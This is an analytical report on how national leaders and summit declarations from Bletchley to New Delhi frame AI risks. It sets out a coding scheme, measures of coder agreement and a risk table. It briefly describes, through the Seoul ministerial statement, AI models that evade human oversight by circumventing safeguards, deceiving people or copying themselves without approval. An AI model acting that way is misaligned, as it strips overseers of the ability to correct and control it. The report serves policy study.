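# How Heads of Government Describe AI Risk in Summit Speeches, and Which Risks Drop Out

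## The summits and the people who speak at them

Since 2023, heads of state and government have spoken about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at many international meetings. Some of these meetings deal only with AI, while others are older gatherings, such as the yearly session of the United Nations General Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), five delegations raised AI at the General Assembly in 2022, and in September 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 statements.

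Leaders disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Some warn of machines that people cannot stop, others of lost jobs or a rival country pulling ahead, and the emphasis has changed from one summit to the next. Comparing their words fairly requires knowing who called each summit, who came, and who wrote the text.

### The meetings

The series of summits began in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023 with a meeting of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, described the group's remit as ranging from copyright to disinformation. On 30 October the leaders welcomed two results of this process, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers (G7, 2023).

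Two days later Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and so started what is now a series. The hosts wanted few people and a narrow subject. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, officials capped attendance at around 100 and put frontier AI at the centre, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Around the same date Britain launched the first safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would give the public sector its own ability to run such tests. (Some governments have since renamed theirs.)

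South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next meeting in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it a "mini summit". The plan in the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* was for leaders to meet by video on the first day, with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol as chairs, and for digital ministers to meet in person on the second. The agenda added innovation and inclusivity to safety.

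France and India co-chaired a larger summit in Paris in February 2025. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, reports more than 1,000 participants and interprets the new name as a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The preparations also involved more people than those for Bletchley. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) mentions a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, and contact groups in which more than 800 people had taken part since the summer of 2024.

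India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Journey for Inclusive Growth* (2026), from the government's Mann ki Baat, translates the summit's Sanskrit motto as "Welfare for All, Happiness for All". *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants. This figure isn't comparable with Bletchley's 100, because Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and it included a large exhibition. *Highlights from the AI Expo and Summit* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, gives a more useful figure of over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. CSIS reports "several dozen" heads of state in Paris, so Delhi may have been no bigger at the top level, if the two counts mean the same thing.

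Switzerland will hold the next summit in the series, in Geneva in June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The host of a series summit picks its name, its theme and most of its guests, which partly explains why the agenda changes so much between summits. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), contrasts this "prestige diplomacy" with the "collective governance" of the United Nations process. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, and every member state has a seat. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva in July 2026.

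Attendance figures for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The Dialogue provides less evidence about leaders than its size suggests. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States sent a White House adviser and the EU sent a director-general from the European Commission.

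The General Assembly's General Debate, held in New York each September, is a much richer source because heads of state and government go there to set out their positions. In 2026 France used its Security Council presidency to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

Leaders of the large economies have also kept AI on their own agendas. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, the G7 (2025) leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", and at Évian in France a year later they had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The G20, a wider group of major economies, meets on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Miami resort owned by President Donald Trump's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expect AI to be a major topic there. South Africa, a founding member, will be absent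 (Menéndez, *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*). Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' views, is divided into growth, energy and technology, and includes "super intelligence" under technology. Britain holds the G20 presidency after the Miami summit.

| Occasion | Date | Host | Size | Official theme or stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | May–October 2023 | Japan | Seven countries | Generative AI |
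| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 100 people, some 30 countries | Safety of frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Ten countries and the EU signed at leaders' level | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 1,000 people, over 100 countries | Public service AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust; global governance |
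| G7 summit, Kananaskis | 15–17 June 2025 | Canada | Seven countries | "AI for Prosperity" (title of the AI statement) |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | 600,000 recorded participants, over 20 heads of state | "Welfare for All, Happiness for All" |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | 163 delegations by CADE's account, over 170 by EEAS's | Opportunities; the AI divide; safe and trustworthy AI; human rights and oversight |
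| UN General Assembly, General Debate | 22–28 September 2026 | United Nations, New York | 194 statements | "Restoring trust, managing transformation" |
| G20 summit, Miami | 14–15 December 2026 | United States | G20 without South Africa | Growth, energy and technology, in Global Governance Media's headings |
| AI summit, Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
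| G20 under British presidency | 2027 | United Kingdom | Still to come | Still to come |

### Speeches, declarations and strategies

A government makes its views on AI public through its leader's speeches, the declarations it signs and its national strategy. Different people write each of these.

Advisers usually draft a leader's speech, but no foreign government has to agree to the wording, so the leader can be vivid or rude. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron answered Trump's line about drilling for oil with "plug baby, plug", a boast about French nuclear power that would be cut from a joint text. Speeches at the United Nations are somewhat less free. Massoud (2026), in *UNGA 2026*, quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, who finds many of the formal proceedings there "tightly choreographed" and in line with long-standing positions.

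A declaration is a joint text that governments negotiate, and it has no legal force. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* calls the principles that the summit would help to advance "voluntary and non-binding". Officials do most of the work before any leader arrives. For Bletchley, two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and AI companies about two months ahead. At the G20, this job falls to the "sherpas", senior officials who act for their leaders. Their last meeting before Miami runs from 10 to 12 December, and The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026) says it is meant to resolve disagreements before the leaders meet.

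Because each government can refuse to sign, drafters look for wording that everyone can accept, but they do not always find it. In Paris, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final text, while the United States and Britain refused for different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to CSIS, the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A refusal to sign is therefore also evidence, but only when the government explains it.

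The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is easy to confuse with a declaration. The United Kingdom, as chair, issued it after the summit as its own statement. Other countries took part in the discussions it describes but did not sign it.

A national strategy is a plan that government departments write for their own country. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021, written by two ministries and the Office for Artificial Intelligence, set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower".

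That strategy also shows how differently one government can describe AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, contrasts it with a speech that Boris Johnson gave to the UN General Assembly in 2019, a few months after he became prime minister. Johnson asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to look after the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Two years later, with Johnson still in office, his departments wrote mainly about bias, lack of transparency and disruption to the labour market, and left catastrophic risk to a section at the end that proposed future work on it. A likely explanation is that Johnson had to hold an audience for a few minutes, whereas the departments had to say what existing regulators would do next.

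Governments sometimes deliberately address different AI risks in different places. Before Bletchley, British officials wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were serious risks, but that existing international forums and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with them. For Britain, they pointed to a recent white paper on AI regulation. Someone who read only the summit papers could wrongly conclude that the British government had stopped caring about bias. It is safest to compare texts of the same kind, either one summit speech with another or an old strategy with the one that replaced it.

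### Who counts as a leader

Neither President Joe Biden nor President Macron went to Bletchley, LBC reported in *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023). Kamala Harris, then vice president, represented the United States. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance represented the Trump administration and gave his first speech abroad as vice president. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary by the US-India business forum USISPF, lists Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as the guest for China.

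Counting only presidents and prime ministers would therefore exclude the United States from both Bletchley and Paris, and China from Paris. These are the two countries that matter most to the subject. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of findings by the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. So "leader" has to cover heads of state or government and also any deputy or minister who speaks or signs in their place. A vice president may have his or her own style and ambitions, and the president might have put things differently, so the speaker's office should be stated every time.

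The rule still excludes many people. The digital ministers who met on the second day in Seoul spoke for their ministries, and Katie Strickland, who spoke at the Global Dialogue, is a White House adviser. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats" shortly before the 2026 General Assembly opened, but he does not lead a government.

### The dangers leaders describe

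Most of what leaders say about AI risk falls into six categories. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Another is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons. The British hosts chose these two for Bletchley because they thought them the most likely to arise with frontier AI.

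Falling behind is a competitive risk, in which rivals gain more from AI or rules slow a country's own use of it. Vance raised it in Paris when he warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology. It differs from the other risks because a leader who fears falling behind will usually want more AI, and sooner.

Labour disruption means AI removes or worsens jobs faster than workers can adjust. Unequal access means some countries or people cannot share in AI's benefits or have no say in decisions about it. The G7 leaders at Kananaskis acknowledged developing countries' fear of "exclusion from today's technological revolution". Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination by biased software or the spread of false information. These categories overlap. A fake video that a criminal makes to ruin someone is both a misuse and a present harm, and a leader who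 mentions it may be thinking of either.

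## How to tell which risk a speech describes

Careful readers can disagree about which of these six categories a leader's sentence belongs in. Political communication researchers have faced this problem for decades with newspapers and parliamentary debates, and most of their methods also work on summit speeches.

### Frames, mentions and silence

A common starting point is the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing. In his account, writers and speakers frame an issue by selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, so that the audience sees the issue in a particular way. They can use a frame to define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though Entman did not expect every frame to include all four.

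In an invented example, a prime minister says that AI companies are selling systems they do not know how to switch off, that this is reckless, and that parliament will make them apply for a licence. This is a complete frame of loss of control. If the prime minister says only that AI brings "risks such as loss of control" and moves on to trade, the speech mentions the risk but does not frame it. If the subject never comes up, the speech is silent on it.

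A risk therefore counts as framed if the speaker names it and adds a cause, a judgement or a remedy. This standard is low, since one word such as "reckless" is enough to meet it. But requiring all four parts would leave very little to study, because leaders often give AI only a sentence or two. It helps if the coders, the people who label the texts, also record which of the four parts they found.

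Counting how many speeches mention a topic can give a different result from counting how many frame it in a particular way. Crisis Group's *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2025), an analysis of 191 speeches at that year's UN General Debate, has an example from outside AI. In 2022, 138 countries brought up the war in Ukraine, and 38 of them did so without mentioning Russia. In 2025, 106 countries brought it up, and 51 left Russia out. A count of mentions alone would show a fall of about a quarter, but the number of countries that also mentioned Russia fell by almost half, from 100 to 55.

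Unlike Entman, sociologists use "frame" to mean the schemas by which people make sense of the world. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses the word this way in its analysis of interviews with AI professionals and millions of articles and posts. Entman's frames are easier to find in a speech because they are in the text. A president may privately fear losing control of AI without saying so, and the transcript would not show it.

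Leaders sometimes name a risk to deny it. According to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that warnings about AI safety were a hoax. The risk has not dropped out of such a speech, but the speaker is not warning about it, so coders can record it as a mention and mark it "denied".

### A short codebook

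The codebook below is a written set of rules that coders use to label the six risks. Most of its examples come from two collections of highlights by Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats. These are Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) and *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, which covers the first day of the 2025 debate.

| Risk | Use this label when the speaker says that | Do not use it when | Example from the General Debate |
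|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them | "Control" refers to exports, borders or companies | Israel, 2023: machines could come to control humans |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm | The harm is an accident or a side effect | Monaco, 2023: cyberattacks with AI on critical infrastructure |
| Falling behind | Rivals gain more from AI, or rules slow the country's own use | The complaint is that others shut the country out | Morocco, 2025: countries that do not use AI waste economic opportunities |
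| Labour disruption | AI removes or worsens jobs faster than workers can adjust | The speaker promises new jobs and names no loss | Israel, 2023: the "decimation of jobs" |
| Unequal access | Some countries or people have no share in AI's benefits or in decisions about it | The speaker wants to lead, not to be let in | Germany, 2023: divides grow if only richer countries have access |
| Present harms | AI systems already in use do damage | The speaker only predicts the harm | Chile, 2023: boys at a school made pornographic images of a girl with AI |

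The Chilean example also belongs under misuse, and coders should give it both labels. If they had to choose one, the totals would depend on which category each coder thought of first.

Some speakers propose a remedy without naming the risk it addresses. The coder may infer the risk only if the remedy would make little sense against any other, and should mark it "implied". If a speaker warns of "risks" in general, the coder should use the label "unspecified".

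Coders also have to read beyond the sentence they are labelling. In 2023 Malta's speaker told the General Assembly that it can "often seem like society has lost control", and that generative AI made this seem truer than ever. Digital Watch Observatory listed these words under the heading "Existential threat?", next to Israel's warning. But the speaker went on to blame "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" and to argue that AI would do good if leaders made the right decisions. The passage should be coded as denying a loss of control. Diplo's experts had refined the list after its AI system drafted it, but the mistake remained.

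### Three hard cases

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, a study of African governments by Iluobe and Selvan (2026), opens with a line from Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A program that searches for "worries" near "AI" would record a warning about AI, but the risk Abiy describes is falling behind. In his frame, the problem is "our slumber", the judgement is that it is worse than AI, and the implied remedy is to wake up.

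Unequal access fits less well, even though Ethiopia is a poor country with little say over AI, because Abiy faults "our" slumber and does not accuse anyone of keeping Ethiopia out. His other statements also support this reading. In February 2026 he told parliament that AI was "among our first priorities" and that preparing today was essential in an increasingly competitive world, as ENA's *Ethiopia's First AI University to Become Functional Next Ethiopian Year* (2026) reports. The sentence about slumber also contains a second, weaker code for unspecified AI risk, because Abiy's comparison only makes sense if AI is at least somewhat worrying. The English wording comes from a broadcaster's headline, so it is weak evidence that he gave no cause.

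Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote on social media on 22 September 2026 that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight". Wong proposes a remedy but does not say in that sentence what would go wrong without it. He only implies the cause, which is that AI systems could start to act on their own. The natural label is loss of control, framed, with the cause marked "implied". Some doubt remains, because diplomats negotiating about autonomous weapons also speak of "human control", meaning that a person should decide when to fire.

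The occasion for Wong's post removes most of the doubt about which risk he meant. He was joining the leaders of 19 other countries and the European Commission in a declaration on frontier AI, led by Finland and Norway. According to AsiaOne's summary, the signatories warn that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks if the models go "rogue" because they are not properly managed. They also propose remedies, including common standards and perhaps a new international institution, and they do not want the gap in access between countries to widen. The declaration therefore frames the risk as loss of control and also mentions unequal access. Its wording should not be recorded as Wong's own, though, because many governments had to agree on it.

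The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 mentions "potential security aspects" without identifying a problem or its cause. The phrase could cover a criminal who uses AI to break into a power grid or an AI agent that breaks out of a test, and "potential" leaves open whether there is any danger at all. This is a faint mention, and "unspecified" is a safer label for it than "misuse", even though governments usually mean attacks when they talk about security.

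### Word counts, human coders and language models

The simplest method is to use a program to count how often terms such as "catastrophic" or "jobs" appear. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, and it works fairly well on declarations, whose drafters tend to reuse agreed terms, but it makes large mistakes on speeches. In the speech in which he called the warnings a hoax, Trump also said that his administration would replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", so a search for "AI" will miss much of what American officials say from then on. Word counts also ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "humans must control machines" from "machines must control humans". For this reason, Anthis and colleagues avoided the older topic-finding methods, which treat a text as an unordered bag of words.

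Human coders can follow irony, denial and context, but they are slow, and coders who know who is speaking may hear what they expect to hear. Iluobe and Selvan read and coded by hand because their 35 speeches and statements were too few and too varied to train a classifier. The usual check is to have two people code the same texts separately and compare the results.

Simple percentages flatter coders, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

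kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, two coders read 100 sentences, decide whether each one describes a risk, and agree on 80. Each coder says "yes" to half of the sentences, so by chance both would say "yes" to 25 and both would say "no" to 25, making 50 agreements. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

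The correction makes a much larger difference for rare risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each coder finds loss of control in 10 of the 100 sentences, with no overlap. They still disagree on 20 sentences and agree on 80, but all 80 are sentences where neither coder found the risk. We would expect them to agree on 82 by chance (81 where both say "no" and one where both say "yes"). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

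Language models may be able to interpret speeches almost as well as a human reader and as quickly as a word count. Kubli (2025), in *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, tested this with Llama 3, a model anyone can download, on 133 European Parliament debates between 2000 and 2023 that mentioned AI, a total of 5,019 speeches and 19,538 sentences. The model first decided whether a sentence contained a frame, then reread the sentence together with its own reasoning to check the decision, and then wrote a short summary. It proposed 83 possible frames from batches of these summaries, which human review cut to 11 labels, including "no frame". Finally, the model rated how well each label fitted each sentence on a scale from 1 to 7 and chose among the best.

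To check the results, two research assistants separately coded 1,250 sentences. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a sentence contained a frame and 83% of the time on which frame it was. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for the first task and 0.60 for the second. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below about 0.67, so the human coding was a weak benchmark for the type of frame.

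The model matched this benchmark 84% of the time on whether a sentence contained a frame and 79% of the time on the frame's type. Both figures are probably too high, because Kubli tested the model only on the 996 sentences where the two assistants agreed, which left out the hard fifth of the sample. When the model identified a frame, it was almost always right, but it missed about 22% of the frames, so it would undercount them in a large collection of speeches.

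Precision on the type of frame was only 0.40, so on average a label was right four times in ten. This is hard to reconcile with 79% accuracy unless 0.40 is an average over all the labels, with good results on the common ones and bad results on the rare ones. That would be a serious weakness here, since the most alarming risks are among the rarest. The labels are also too coarse to show which risk a speech describes. Kubli's list has separate labels for "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns", but a sentence about lost jobs and a sentence about runaway machines could both fall under either.

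Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so they would probably make fewer reading errors. But they would not settle the right answer when two trained people disagree. A sensible procedure is to have a model label everything, have two people code a sample that includes the difficult sentences, and publish the results separately for each risk.

### Counting speeches at the United Nations

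The largest body of comparable speeches is the UN General Debate Corpus. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) introduced it with 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014, all in English, and the collection has since grown. Almost every member state speaks every year, and no vote depends on the speeches. A spokesperson for Germany's mission told the researchers that the speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Diplomats may plan the debate carefully, but they are freer there than when they vote.

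The corpus also includes many speeches by people other than presidents and prime ministers. Of the 4,311 speeches that Baturo and colleagues classify by the speaker's rank, heads of state or government gave 44%. Vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers gave 49%, and countries' representatives to the UN gave the rest. In 2025, by Crisis Group's count, presidents and prime ministers gave 119 of 191 speeches, or 62%. An apparent trend in what "leaders" say at the UN may therefore partly reflect a change in who spoke.

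Several organisations have counted how many speakers mention AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recalled in 2023 that when he raised AI in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. The later counts are much higher.

| Year | Speeches that raise AI | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | Center on International Cooperation |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch Observatory |
| 2025, first day only | At least 10 of 34 countries | Tally from Digital Watch Observatory's highlights |
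| 2026 | 128 of 194 | Center on International Cooperation |

The 2023 figure is from Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The 2025 figure is a minimum, because highlights leave things out and Diplo's AI system produced the report from recordings, with a warning about possible errors. The rise from 5 to 128 is far too steep to come from different counting rules, though smaller differences could. For example, Digital Watch Observatory's longer list for 2023 names 41 speakers under AI instead of 39, and it includes at least one of them, Costa Rica, only because of autonomous weapons.

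These totals also cover every kind of remark about AI. The 2023 list includes India for urging responsible use and Turkmenistan for saying that AI can improve people's lives. Only four countries appear under "Existential threat?". One of them, Malta, belongs under another heading, and another, St Vincent and the Grenadines, only listed AI with climate change and nuclear weapons. So at most two of the 39 speeches, those of Israel's prime minister and Britain's deputy prime minister, described loss of control at any length.

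### Translation, length, occasion and silence

Most leaders do not speak English at the UN, and UN staff translate what they say. The French *sécurité* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean either "safety" or "security", so the translator may decide whether a speaker seems to fear faulty machines or foreign hackers. Kubli ran speeches in 15 languages through Google Translate and left out speeches in several others, including Latvian and Maltese. English speeches need care too. The transcripts on the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), a page from its automatic transcription service, are not official records, according to a notice there.

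Speeches also differ in length. The average General Debate speech had 8,230 words in 1970 and 1,451 in 2014, according to Baturo and colleagues. A hundred words on AI would take up about 1% of the first and 7% of the second. In 2023 all digital subjects made up 2.51% of the words in the debate, or about 36 words in a speech of the 2014 length. A speaker can name a danger in 36 words but will struggle to explain it, judge it and propose a remedy as well. Many mentions would probably have been frames if the speaker had had more time. It is better to record whether each speech frames or mentions a risk than to count words, and to compare speeches of similar length where possible.

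What a leader says about AI also depends on the occasion. A leader at an AI summit has to talk about AI, but at the UN General Assembly AI competes with wars and debt for time in the speech. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said there in 2023 that the climate crisis was taking up all the oxygen. If a president warns about AI at a summit in February and does not mention it in New York in September, the only thing that changed may be the agenda.

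Omissions are the hardest part of a speech to interpret. The leader may have left the subject to a minister, as many do with technology, and a count of leaders' speeches will then miss a subject on which the government has a detailed policy. Leaders also choose their words for effect. In 2012 President Barack Obama told the UN General Assembly that no one could contain a nuclear-armed Iran, and a year later he offered Iran diplomacy. As Baturo and colleagues point out, the two governments were holding secret talks at the time. The softer speech served those talks and is not evidence that Obama had stopped worrying about an Iranian bomb.

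## What the four summit declarations say about risk

The four summits so far produced five texts, because in Seoul the leaders issued one declaration and their ministers another a day later. All five are short enough to code sentence by sentence. A risk counts here as a mention, not a frame, if it appears only in a list with a single verdict or remedy for the whole list.

### Bletchley: two risks in full

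In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the 28 countries and the European Union represented at the summit first describe AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its spread into housing, schools, hospitals and courts. They then acknowledge "significant risks" in these parts of daily life and list the matters that governments need to address, among them privacy, fairness and "bias mitigation". They call all of these critically important. They also note that AI can manipulate content or generate deceptive content.

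In the fourth paragraph, the signatories describe two risks from frontier AI, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. They say these risks arise because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They judge that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", and they worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They say developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them, and they promise that governments will build their own expertise and support an international research network.

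That covers all four parts of Entman's definition, for both misuse and loss of control. The signatories also frame unequal access, more briefly, when they ask for help for developing countries to build AI capacity. And they ask governments to consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which could reassure anyone who expected the summit to lead to strict rules.

Ritchie and colleagues describe the declaration as the first major international one on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

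### Seoul: the leaders and their ministers

The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May 2024. They refer to risk four times but never name a specific danger. They want a "risk-based approach" to "the broad range of risks from AI", and they recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, but they don't explain why these organisations have it. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they promise to cooperate on safety research, but they don't specify which harms it should prevent, so readers would have to infer them from Bletchley.

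The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were far more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit, describes two kinds of "severe risks". A model could help "non-state actors" to develop, produce or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could be able or inclined to "evade human oversight". It might do the latter by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without "explicit human approval or permission". The remedies include better evidence about AI agents, tests by safety institutes and safeguards that keep meaningful human oversight possible.

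The leaders' text doesn't mention loss of control, while the ministers' text describes it more precisely than the Bletchley declaration did. The more likely explanation is a division of labour, in which the leaders endorsed three broad themes in about 680 words and left ministers to fill in the detail. A dispute between governments can't explain the difference, because all ten countries in the leaders' session also appear in the ministers' statement. Asia Economy's *President Yoon*, a report on the leaders' session, describes the South Korean president stressing cooperation between government, companies, academics and civil society, and promoting a Korean safety institute.

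Going by the Seoul leaders' text alone, loss of control dropped out less than seven months after Bletchley. But the ministers' text is the better one to compare with Bletchley, since 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed it. (Brazil, China and Ireland did not; Mexico and New Zealand were new.) On that comparison, loss of control dropped out in Paris in February 2025. Because China did not sign the ministers' text, Bletchley is the only declaration in the series in which it has joined other countries in describing this risk.

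The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Computer Weekly treated this plan as the main news of the day in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

### Paris: jobs and energy in, thresholds out

The Paris text, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", contains no thresholds. In the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories first describe AI as a "major paradigm shift" and state the need to bridge digital divides. They then list their priorities, which are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without too much market concentration, a good future for workers, sustainability, and better coordination of international governance.

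The word "risk" appears once, near the end, where the signatories promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and hear. In the same paragraph they thank the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. The declaration doesn't mention weapons or systems that escape human control.

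Work and energy get more attention than before. The signatories want a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and they welcome an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. They also say it is urgent to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity.

Published totals of signatories vary. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, including the Vatican. Late additions probably explain the difference, as they certainly did a year later in New Delhi. None of the totals includes the United States or Britain.

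### New Delhi: a text without "risk" or "safety"

In New Delhi the signatories organised their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The copy that an Indian embassy published for the AI Impact Summit (2026) has one short passage on danger, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories refer vaguely to "potential security aspects" and write that a deeper understanding of these remains important. They recommend voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

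Anda Bologa correctly noted in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that this declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". It also omits "safe", "harm", "threat" and "misuse", and uses "security" twice. Bologa slightly misquotes the security passage. In her version the security aspects themselves remain important, but the signatories wrote that understanding them remains important, which commits them to even less. DFRLab made a bigger mistake by crediting the declaration with acknowledging AI's risks as well as its promise, which no passage does.

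The words "risk" and "safety" were already missing from the declaration before the summit began. On 10 February, more than a week before the adoption, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It contains neither word and is nearly identical to the final text, apart from the placeholders A, B and C for the countries' names. The draft's label shows that at least one earlier version existed, so if Indian officials or their partners cut anything about risk, they did so before this draft.

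Reports give both 88 and 91 signatories for the New Delhi Declaration because three countries joined after the first announcement. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it dates from between the two counts. Its two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

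The safest count is that 91 countries and organisations, 89 of them countries, had endorsed the declaration by 24 February 2026. The total may have grown again since. Spain is number 75 on the embassy's list but number 78 on a later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), and three extra names would bring the number of countries to 92.

### Seven risks in five texts

The table lists bias separately from other present harms and includes the environment, because both come up in arguments about what the later summits gained or lost.

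| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Framed | Absent | Framed | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse | Framed | Absent | Framed | Mentioned | Absent |
| Falling behind | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Labour disruption | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Unequal access | Framed | Mentioned | Framed | Framed | Framed |
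| Bias | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Environment | Absent | Mentioned | Framed | Framed | Framed |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Information integrity" in the Paris text could refer to deliberate disinformation or to chatbots that get facts wrong, and the "mentioned" label under misuse relies on the first, more generous reading. The Paris passage on jobs doesn't predict job losses, but it implies the risk, since governments would hardly need observatories to anticipate AI's effects on workplaces if they expected all of those effects to be welcome.

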